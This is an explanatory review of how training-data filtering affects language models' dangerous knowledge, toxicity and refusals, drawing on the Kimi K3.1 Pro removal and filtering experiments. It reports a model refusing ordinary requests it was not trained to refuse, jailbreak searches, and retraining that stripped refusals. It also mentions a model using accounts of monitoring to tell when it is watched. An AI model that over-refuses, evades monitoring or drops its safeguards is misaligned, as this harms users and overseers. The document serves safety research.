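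In another test, a weak classifier labelled the training data for a stronger one. The stronger token classifier outperformed the weak one, but the stronger document classifier did worse than the weak one. A developer with poor labels may therefore gain more from token filtering than one with good labels.

Other methods try to limit how target text that gets past the filter affects the model. The best known is gradient routing, which Rathi and Radford credit to Cloud and colleagues (2024) and Shilov and colleagues (2025). Training text can normally adjust all of a model's parameters, but with gradient routing, text labelled as dangerous adjusts only a reserved group, which the developer can delete after training.

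The method is meant to make the reserved parameters handle the dangerous subject. If it does, the model would also use them to predict unlabelled dangerous documents, and would store much of what it learned from those documents there. Deleting the parameters would then remove knowledge from documents that the classifier had missed. With an ordinary filter, those documents would have trained the whole model. The method's success depends on how cleanly the model separates the dangerous subject from others, because any dangerous knowledge stored elsewhere survives the deletion.

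A different approach is to suppress the dangerous knowledge in a finished model and then train a new model from scratch to imitate it. Rathi and Radford cite work by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which the new model matched one trained only on harmless data. The second training run would be expensive for a company building a leading model.

Neither method deals with the statistics textbook, which nobody would label as dangerous. Rathi and Radford suggest, as future work, choosing what to remove by its estimated effect on the dangerous ability instead of by its subject. This approach would give developers a harder choice, because the text that most improves a dangerous ability might be text that every useful model needs.

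### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a rare before-and-after measurement from a very large model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the midtraining data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

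Press coverage was less specific about the training stage at which the removal happened. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, says it covered the "training corpus" and the reinforcement learning, a description that could include pretraining. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which the company had released in July. Moonshot therefore seems to have left the original pretraining unchanged, and K3.1 Pro probably inherited whatever K3 had learned about security during pretraining.

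Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
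|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. The released K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking than K3.

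General coding skill probably explains much of what remained. Writing an exploit involves reading unfamiliar code, running programs, working out why an attempt failed and trying again, all of which ordinary software work teaches. The test also supplied the source code and a hint, so the model needed less specialist knowledge than finding the flaw unaided would have required.

*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports results from an outside testing firm, Artificial Analysis, that fit this explanation. Between K3 and K3.1 Pro, scores rose from 13% to 67% on a test of general work in a computer terminal, from 58% to 95% on one test of hacking skills, and from 41% to 64% on an index of several hacking tests. Gains were much smaller on tests that depend more on knowledge and reasoning, such as a rise from 47% to 52% on a set of very hard academic questions.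 The model had mostly become better at carrying out long tasks with tools, and hacking is one of those tasks.

Two other explanations are possible. The model may have drawn on security knowledge from K3's pretraining, which more coding practice made usable. Moonshot may also have failed to remove some security material. The published comparison can't separate these explanations from general skill, because both versions of K3.1 Pro shared the same pretraining and ordinary coding tasks. A third version, trained from scratch without security text, would show how much the pretraining contributed.

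In the medical experiments, Rathi and Radford removed the target material from the start of training and tested mainly medical knowledge, which a model can hardly work out from other subjects. Moonshot removed its target material late and tested a practical skill that overlaps heavily with one it wanted to keep. If ordinary code teaches most of that skill, catching the last few security documents will do little to reduce it, so missing one does little harm. Removing enough code to reduce the skill substantially would damage the programming ability that customers want.

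Maier reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that pushed hacking ability beyond what was already available, a more limited goal than making the model safe from misuse. The company rated K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested the model on three simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it did about as well as a leading closed model that Anthropic had released in June. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, even though the security material had been removed from its training data.

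## Harmless documents removed from training data

When a curation filter flags a harmless document, the model never trains on it. The loss is usually small because other documents cover the same material. In the earlier example, a model learned a procedure once it had trained on 50 documents describing it. If the same threshold applies to harmless facts, and a filter wrongly removes a random 8% of harmless documents, the model still learns a fact that appears in 1,000 documents because about 920 remain. If a fact appears in only 52 documents, the filter removes about four on average, which usually leaves fewer than the 50 needed.

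Random filtering errors mostly remove rare facts from the training data. A real classifier can also remove common facts, because its mistakes tend to fall on subjects close to the one it is meant to filter out.

The loss also depends on how much other text the developer has. A company with more text than it can use can replace what the filter removes, but one that already trains on everything it can find in a specialist field has to repeat documents or train on less. The two main experiments on weapons-related filtering avoided this problem. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some documents until their filtered models had trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered model, and Chen and colleagues drew their filtered collection from a larger pool. This made the comparisons fair, but it also meant that neither experiment measured the effect of having less text.

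### A keyword list with and without a second check

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove text about biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. To build their keyword list, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on such subjects and then check that each term was relevant. They kept a term if at least 40% of its appearances in their labelled biology papers were in papers on those subjects, so up to 60% could be in ordinary biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, including "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics". The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them.

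The strictest filter removed every document the list flagged. This was 8.42% of the 410 million documents of general web text (about 34.5 million) and 9.36% of the 89 million documents in the final training phase.

Most of these documents were probably harmless. To help train their second-stage classifier, the researchers had a language model label about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had flagged, and the model found target knowledge in about 11% of them. If that sample was typical, the list removed roughly 30 million harmless web documents along with about 4 million harmful ones. On the researchers' two test sets, the list had 98% recall and much higher precision, at 58% and 44%, but more than a third of the documents in those sets contained target knowledge.

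The second-stage classifier splits long documents into chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. A long document therefore has more chances to be flagged by mistake. The researchers tried two thresholds:

- At 0.5, the filter removed 0.94% of the web documents and 2.02% of the final-phase documents.
- At 0.0105, it removed 4.96% of the final-phase documents.

If the scores were accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 would give misses and false alarms equal weight, while a threshold of 0.0105 would give a miss about 94 times as much weight. The researchers say they deliberately erred towards over-filtering to reduce misses.

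They trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on each version of the data. The table combines their results with those for the 0.5 threshold, which come from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a page EleutherAI published with the models. The two target tests use questions about biology related to weapons. The first presents four possible answers together, and the second presents them one at a time for the model to rate. Guessing would score 25% on both. Among the general tests, MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, PIQA and HellaSwag test common sense, and LAMBADA tests whether the model can predict the last word of a passage. All scores are percentages.

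| Filter on web text | Filter in final phase | Target, answers shown | Target, answers hidden | Target average | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 | 56.0 |
| Classifier at 0.5 | Classifier at 0.5 | 38.0 | 29.4 | 33.7 | 44.1 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 55.3 | 55.8 |
| Classifier at 0.0105 | Classifier at 0.0105 | 35.3 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 57.4 |
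| Classifier at 0.0105 | Keywords only | 36.8 | 25.2 | 31.0 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 56.2 |
| Keywords only | Classifier at 0.0105 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 30.4 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords only | Keywords only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 29.9 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |

The unfiltered model's target average was 14.7 points above chance. Filtering at 0.5 removed about 41% of that margin, filtering at 0.0105 removed 62%, and the keyword list alone removed 67%. The keyword list dropped about nine times as many web documents as the 0.5 filter. Filtering at 0.0105 provided most of the keyword list's extra protection over the 0.5 filter, with a target average only 0.6 points higher than with keywords alone.

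The general scores show little damage from filtering, although some of the differences are misleading. Several filtered models have a higher general average than the unfiltered one, almost entirely because of LAMBADA, a test that seems to be very sensitive to the training stage. EleutherAI reports that the unfiltered model scored 63% on it after training on the web text and 47% after the final phase. Without LAMBADA, the six general averages lie between 58.3% and 59.2%, with the keyword-only model lowest.

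Wrongful removals may matter more in the final phase, judging by the MMLU scores. Using the classifier there instead of keywords alone raised MMLU by 1.6 points when the web text had the strict filter and by 0.8 points when it had the weaker one. Using the classifier on the web text brought no such gain. A plausible reason is that the final phase is smaller and much richer in scientific papers, so each paper has fewer substitutes. In one version of the final phase, the researchers also refilled the gaps with documents that the keyword list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text similar.

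These differences could still be due to chance, because each row describes a single trained model. After training on the web text alone, the model with the strict filter scored 43.5% on MMLU, the unfiltered model 42.8% and the model with the weaker filter 41.0%. The amount of text removed can't explain that order, since the weaker filter removed less than the strict one.

Building and running the whole two-stage filter, including the second check, took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, so saving compute hardly justifies using keywords alone. In a later post, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), O'Brien worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering, but his concern is that attackers can restore the missing knowledge.

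### What the filter removed by mistake

O'Brien and colleagues published a few randomly chosen documents that the classifier had removed from the final training phase at the 0.0105 threshold. They include a news story about oil prices that mentions the Omicron variant of COVID-19, an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from copying. Another is a set of French translation exercises with a passage on drought monitoring. The researchers suspect that translation exercises caused errors in the classifier, which they had trained only on English text.

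These mistakes look absurd but do little harm, because the model can learn about oil prices from countless other pages. Mistakes that look reasonable probably do more harm. The same sample contains a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, and an answer about making the antibiotic amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria. Each is close enough to the target that the filter has probably removed many similar documents.

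The filter's precision also varied by source. Most of the documents it removed from the final phase were scientific papers, where the researchers expected to find target knowledge. It removed far fewer documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but the researchers judged that most of those removals were mistakes. A single precision figure for the whole collection would not show this difference. A developer could set a higher threshold for sources like StackExchange, where target knowledge is rare, because a lower base rate calls for a higher threshold.

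### Anthropic's threshold sweep

Chen and colleagues tried six ways of finding documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

- a small language model trained on labelled examples, using the constitution method described earlier
- a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the written rules in a prompt
- two methods that compare how well an ordinary model and a model specialised in weapons text predict a document, one with a specialist made by extra training and one with a specialist made by showing it examples
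- a simple classifier based on words and word pairs
- a list of dangerous names, which scores a document by how often they appear

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls getting good labels at scale a critical challenge for data filtering. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. For harmless examples, it answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For harmful ones, a version without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on these documents, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the small trained model came second with 0.94.

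Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole collection would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small model for the main scan. They compared three filters: the small model alone, the small model in parallel with the list of names, and the small model followed by a check from the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each filter, they trained models from scratch at a range of thresholds and compared them with models trained on unfiltered data.

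More aggressive thresholds mainly damaged performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, so the researchers used those subjects to choose between the filters. For the small model only, they also measured performance on prose, computer code, mathematics and MMLU as a whole. Most of these scores declined little across the thresholds. The mathematics scores were noisier, and filtering appeared to help at some thresholds and hurt at others.

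At a threshold of 0.939, the score on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and none of the scores on harmless material fell significantly. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering reduced the score above chance from 8.7 points to 5.8, or by a third. Each score is uncertain by 0.4 points either way, so the reduction could plausibly be from about 25% to 41%. The keyword filter of O'Brien and colleagues reduced its model's score above chance by twice as large a share, but the two studies used different models and targeted different subjects, so this doesn't show that keywords make a better filter.

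Adding the list of names made no consistent difference, perhaps because the small model already caught most documents containing those names. Adding the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the filter worse. Models trained on data from the two-step filter scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, even though the second classifier had done best on the test documents.

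The second check had probably cleared many of the documents from which the models were learning about weapons. Chen and colleagues suggest this may have happened because the real training documents differed from the synthetic ones, or because harm is too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a trained classifier can learn from examples.

Each test document was one model's answer to one exam question, so it was probably short and about a single subject. A real web page might discuss the history of a disease, mention a laboratory method halfway through and end with advertisements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have read the rules correctly and decided that such a page broke none of them, even though the method would help a model answer weapons questions. A difference of 0.02 in F1 on artificial documents couldn't predict which classifier would do better on pages like that.

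O'Brien and colleagues' results support this reading. In the final phase, their second-stage classifier cleared nearly half of the documents the keyword list had flagged, and this worsened the target average by only about half a point. They had trained the classifier partly on the 75,000 labelled web pages, which were the sort of text it would have to classify.

### Text about harm that is not itself harmful

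Many harmless documents get flagged because they discuss something harmful. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into three groups. Toxic pages promote harm or help people cause it. Topical pages discuss a harmful subject for another purpose, such as news, education or treatment. Safe pages have nothing to do with harmful subjects. For example, a website that encourages anorexia is toxic, while clinical guidelines on eating disorders are topical.

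The Microsoft researchers used a prompted language model to sort a million pages from each of three collections that developers use for training. Common Crawl is a largely unfiltered copy of the web, while C4 and FineWeb have already been filtered for quality and offensive words. The last column shows the precision a filter would have if it couldn't tell toxic pages from topical ones and flagged them all.

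| Collection | Toxic pages | Topical pages | Precision if the filter flags both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 55% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 24% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 27% |

Distinguishing toxic pages from topical ones, which discuss harm without being toxic, matters more in the cleaner collections because they contain more news, health and legal pages, which often discuss harm. On FineWeb, a filter based only on subject would remove nearly three topical pages for every toxic one.

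Distinguishing harmful pages from pages that report harm is hard to automate. Mendu and colleagues trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on pages labelled by their prompted model. Its precision on toxic pages was 92% for sexual content but only 59% for hate and violence. Most of its false positives were reports of hateful or violent incidents by writers who didn't endorse them. These reports may quote the same words as hateful pages, so the classifier has to recognise the writer's purpose. The prompted model also misclassified some of these reports, and some of those errors ended up in HarmFormer's training labels. HarmFormer's precision would probably be lower on ordinary web text, because the researchers had removed most of the safe pages from its test set.

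Keeping pages that merely discuss a harmful topic makes the most sense when the filter is meant to change how a model tends to behave rather than what it knows. A developer who wants a less hateful model has little reason to remove news reports about hate crimes. When the filter targets knowledge, the writer's purpose is a poorer guide, because a model can learn a dangerous procedure from a neutral scientific paper as easily as from a terrorist manual. A weapons filter might reasonably keep a news story about a nerve-agent attack and remove a respectable paper that explains how to make the agent.

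The two approaches can conflict over hacking. Mendu and colleagues count tutorials on ethical hacking, which is testing systems with the owner's permission, as topical material worth keeping. Developers who want to reduce a model's hacking ability would have good reason to filter them out. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, Moonshot argues that open-weight models can improve security by letting more organisations check their own software. But the company had removed security-related text from part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and some of that text would presumably have helped the model do those checks. Counting all of it as correctly removed would understate the loss to defenders.

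Sometimes the risk of losing useful text is a reason not to filter at all. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether training on synthetic documents that portray AI favourably makes models behave better, and whether filtering out existing discussion of AI adds to the effect. In most settings, filtering brought only a marginal improvement, which the study concluded didn't justify the complexity or the risk of losing useful data. Adding good examples instead of filtering avoids false positives, but it's unlikely to stop a model from learning harmful knowledge, such as a dangerous recipe.

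Other methods make a false positive more damaging. *DETER* (2026) trains a model to become worse at predicting target text while it learns normally from everything else. If a harmless document ends up in the target set, the model not only fails to learn its contents but is trained to predict them less well. The study didn't vary the quality of the classifier, so it doesn't show how much damage such mistakes would do.

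### Losses that nobody reports

When a live filter blocks a harmless request, the user sees the refusal and can complain. If a curation filter removes a harmless document, its writer doesn't find out, and a user who asks about the missing subject gets a worse answer. That answer may sound confident, like the filtered medical model's claim that bone cysts are bacteria. Neither the user nor the company can easily tell whether the filter caused the mistake.

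Companies depend on benchmarks to detect the damage from removing harmless documents, but broad benchmarks can miss the loss of an entire subject. MMLU covers 57 topics. If they counted equally and a filter lowered accuracy on one from 45% to the 25% expected from guessing, the overall score would fall by about 0.35 points. Most of the MMLU differences O'Brien and colleagues found between their filtered and unfiltered models were larger than that, and even those may have been due to chance.

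Tests of neighbouring subjects are more sensitive, but the closest neighbours are hard to classify. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their separate test of harmless biology because those subjects overlapped with the target questions. Yet harmless documents on these subjects are the ones the filter is most likely to remove by mistake. A fall in the virology score could mean that the filter had worked, that it had removed too much, or both.

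Tests on small models can also understate the knowledge lost to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only 45% on MMLU, and the one in Anthropic's experiment was less than 9 points above chance on the weapons questions. Such models probably never learned many of the rare facts that a larger model would, so a filter can't take those facts away. The same filter might therefore do more visible damage to a larger model's specialist knowledge, even if losing common material affects the larger model less.

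Developers can check for false positives more directly, because they have the removed documents. They can estimate precision by reading a random sample. Chen and colleagues reviewed some of their flagged documents this way and found that they matched the intended target. Outsiders usually can't do the same. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, withheld their removed documents because releasing them would give an attacker a convenient set of dangerous texts.

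A sample of removed documents shows how many were harmless, but not whether removing them made the model worse. To test that, a developer could write questions based on the harmless documents and compare models trained with and without the filter. O'Brien and colleagues used a similar method to test for the knowledge their filter was meant to remove, having a language model write 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers. If the filtered model did much worse on the questions from harmless documents, the developer would know which subjects the filter had weakened. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could then train dual-use material back into the model fairly efficiently, without starting from scratch.

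## How filtered training data affects recognising and refusing harm

Removing a harmful document from the training data can have a drawback even when the filter classified it correctly. A model trained on very few insults may be bad at recognising them, which may make it harder to train the model not to produce them. Most evidence for this comes from filters for toxic text, meaning text that is abusive, threatening, obscene or sexually explicit. Experiments with filters for technical knowledge have mostly found the opposite.

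### Less toxic output, worse detection

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They scored the documents in two public collections with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. For each of five thresholds, they removed the documents that scored above it and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest. To measure toxic output, they gave each model prompts likely to draw out offensive text and scored the results with Perspective API. To measure detection, they trained each model further on labelled examples of hateful or offensive text and tested it on new ones.

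The table shows the results for C4, a web collection described earlier. Both changes are averages over several tests, relative to a model trained on the whole collection. The first row is for an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents instead.

| Threshold | Data kept | Change in detection | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse filter | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| No filter | 100% | 0 | 0 |
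| 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Filtering seems worthwhile down to a threshold of 0.5, where it cut toxic output by a third and detection by under 2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 cut toxic output further but nearly tripled the loss in detection. Most of that loss was on DynaHate, a test designed to fool classifiers. The score on its hardest round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on another test, ToxiGen, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The extra training on labelled examples didn't make up for the data missing from pretraining.

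The strictest filter also removed two-fifths of the collection, but having less to learn from probably doesn't fully explain why the model got worse. Detection improved with the inverse filter, which also removed data, and with a filter for writing quality, even when that filter removed more than half of C4. A bigger uncertainty is how much of the removed text was toxic. Perspective API wrongly flags some neutral text, probably more often at low thresholds, so false positives may explain some of the lost ability.

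### Adding toxic text on purpose

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output in models without post-training to reduce it, but most people use models that have had it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether toxic training data makes such post-training more effective. They kept about 20 billion tokens of C4 in every training mix and varied the share of posts from 4chan, a message board known for abuse, from 0% to 25% of the total. They trained two models on each mix, each with about a billion parameters.

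Their reason for expecting a benefit has to do with how models store concepts. A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space those numbers describe. Models have more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j,

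where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept is at right angles to every other, and a value of 1 means that it shares a line with at least one of them. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, rare concepts were the most entangled, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap. If toxicity is entangled with, say, discussion of religion, then suppressing one will damage the other.

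Tests on the real models gave some support to this idea. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activity of each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens. On average, these classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained with none, and more of them were highly accurate.

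The researchers then used steering, which changes a model's activity as it writes. They pushed the activity of 30 selected heads away from the toxic direction at one of three strengths. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
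|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model without steering but less toxic with it. However, the same strength of steering did more damage to the 4chan model's general ability. Strong steering raised its perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step, by 84%, compared with 32% for the C4 model. Comparing the models at settings where their losses are similar is fairer. With weak steering, the losses were close and the 4chan model was less toxic on both tests. The 4chan model with medium steering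 had about the same loss as the C4 model with strong steering, and was far better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers had used ToxiGen text to look for toxicity in the models' attention heads, which may have made steering work better on that test.

The results for direct preference optimisation, a common post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, are more persuasive because the two models' general performance hardly differed. The C4 model had a loss of 2.71 and the 4chan model 2.73, but they scored 29.67 and 13.02 on RealToxicityPrompts. After training on good examples alone, the difference in scores was much smaller, with 28.00 for the C4 model and 25.78 for the 4chan model. The benefit generally levelled off or shrank once 4chan posts made up more than 10% to 15% of the data.

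Evidence that toxic data helps a model resist attack is weaker. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for strings of text that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of requests to the C4 model and 38.5% of requests to the 4chan model. This difference of 15 requests could easily be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded on at least 80% of requests to each model.

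If a page of abuse makes the finished model easier to control, the cost of missing it in the threshold rule shrinks. That cost could even become negative while such pages are scarce, and then the developer should keep the page even if the classifier is certain that it is toxic. It is hard to say how scarce the pages must be. Li and colleagues treat C4 as clean, but Mendu and colleagues' classifier labelled 2.1% of its pages toxic, so Li and colleagues' experiment compared a little toxic text with a lot.

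A trained model may not need to keep its understanding of toxicity in order to avoid toxic output. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that erases the internal features behind such output. In a small version of GPT-2, the method cut the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.51 to 0.19 and barely affected the prediction of ordinary text. The paper also reports that the method withstood retraining and jailbreaks better than methods that only adjust the output. However, it uses toxic examples to find what to erase, in a model that has already learned the concept, so the results don't show that developers should remove toxic text before training.

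### Training on only the safest text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models comply with harmful requests. They scored web documents for risk from 0, the safest, to 5, and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on several versions of the data. They then post-trained each model on data that included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, even the model pretrained on ordinary data complied with only 1.6% of the harmful test requests.

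The differences appeared when the researchers trained the models a little more on school mathematics problems. Even harmless training unrelated to safety can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model then complied with. From the third row on, each version adds something to the one above it.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
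| All documents | 38.8% |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of documents scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on documents scoring 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons on why such requests are harmful | 23.0% |

The last figure comes from the paper's chart, but its text gives 20.0%. The rewritten documents put sensitive material in an explanatory setting. One turns the caption of a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.

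Maini and colleagues conclude that the model trained only on the safest documents did worse because it had never seen unsafe patterns and so hadn't learned how to respond to them. That is plausible, but their extremely strict filter removed every document scoring 1 or more, including some that the researchers considered informative enough to rewrite. Many of these were probably news, history or health pages that discuss harm without promoting it. The five-point rise could therefore come from losing harmless discussion rather than harmful text. Training a model with only the documents scoring 4 or 5 removed would help to separate the two explanations.

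The biggest improvements came from adding refusals and lessons, which still tell the model about harmful requests but also show it a good response. Another method keeps the unsafe text and marks it. The researchers scattered a warning tag through unsafe passages during pretraining, then had the finished model avoid wording likely to lead to the tag. This cut compliance after the mathematics training to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the tags appeared only in post-training.

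The measures that had helped against an accidental loss of refusals didn't stop a deliberate attack. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) took SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues had released with the full set of measures, and retrained it on harmful requests and answers. It then complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, as did a standard model.

*Beyond Safe Data* proposes inserting a label after every hundred words or so of pretraining text to mark the passage as safe or unsafe. A model that saw these labels in both pretraining and post-training recognised 91% of unsafe answers, against 80% for one that saw them only in post-training. The first model's precision was slightly lower, at 95% against 98%. This supports the view that wide exposure to harmful text helps a model recognise it, at least when the text comes with labels. But the method protected against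 attack only when the company controlled both retraining and use. Without that control, the model complied with 79.5% of harmful requests after adversarial fine-tuning.

Rewriting seems to reduce toxic output. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that models trained on a rewritten collection were much less toxic, with a negligible effect on other tasks. The rewritten text was sometimes blander, with less sarcasm and emotional intensity. That could make models worse at detecting disguised abuse, since it is often sarcastic, and Longpre and colleagues' filtered models did worst on examples meant to deceive.

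### Refusing an unfamiliar subject

Rathi and Radford found that how well a model trained without medical text refuses medical questions depends on how the developer removes the text. If exposure is necessary for recognition, such a model should be bad at refusing them. They trained the largest models from their medical filtering experiment to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. They repeated this three times for each model and tested each trained model on new questions of both kinds.

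- The model trained with medical words hidden refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.
- The model that could see medical words but hadn't learned to predict them refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. It didn't refuse ordinary requests either.
- The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

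Rathi and Radford think the task is easier than detecting toxicity because a model that has had nearly every medical word hidden from it can refuse based on unfamiliar words alone. A toxicity filter leaves toxic words familiar, since most of them also appear in harmless text, so the model has to identify toxicity from how a writer uses them.

This would explain why hiding the words worked better than leaving them visible, but it doesn't fully explain why document filtering failed. Medical words still appear in documents about other subjects, so they would be less clearly unfamiliar to the model trained on the remaining documents. Yet they are even more familiar to the unfiltered model, which didn't have the same trouble with ordinary requests.

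Refusing whatever is unfamiliar is also a crude rule. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to tell neurology papers from papers on infectious disease. These classifiers worked less well on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one, although the filtered models still distinguished medicine from other subjects almost as well. A developer who had filtered both branches would struggle to make the model refuse questions about one but answer questions about the other. The same problem could arise when a curation filter removes harmless documents by mistake. If their subject is as unfamiliar to the model as the dangerous one, refusal training might teach it to refuse both, and a false positive in the training data would become an over-refusal in use. The experiment didn't test this, because its ordinary requests were on subjects that were well covered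 in the training data.

The test also used plain questions without jailbreaks, so it did not measure whether a model that refuses unfamiliar subjects would keep refusing when someone tries to jailbreak it. If a jailbreak worked, the model would have little medical knowledge to provide.

### Knowledge and propensities

As noted earlier, O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering can robustly suppress precise knowledge but not propensities. Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues hold that models sometimes have to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues accept this for propensities but doubt that it applies to facts.

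O'Brien and colleagues tested how filtering affects a model's propensity to comply with harmful requests. They used two models from Maini and colleagues' project, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. When they retrained both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, the filtered model resisted the retraining only slightly more than the ordinary one. It was also substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of a model complying with harmful requests. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' own biology models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about the subject that had been filtered out of their training data.

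This is likely because a few examples can show a model what compliance looks like, while a laboratory procedure has many details that the model can't infer. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, but an attacker would have to obtain that information first.

*Alignment Pretraining* makes a similar distinction. It found that models behaved better after reading about AI systems making good choices in high-stakes situations than if they had not read about such cases. But it still supports filtering technical material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which a model could use to work out when someone is watching.

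Filtering clearly affects propensities, so the hypothesis needs to be worded carefully. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter halved toxic output, and Li and colleagues' C4 model was less toxic than the 4chan models until the researchers intervened. But filtering doesn't seem to make toxic behaviour hard to bring back. Filtering may be enough for a company that mainly wants to avoid offending ordinary users, but it offers little protection against someone who wants toxic output.

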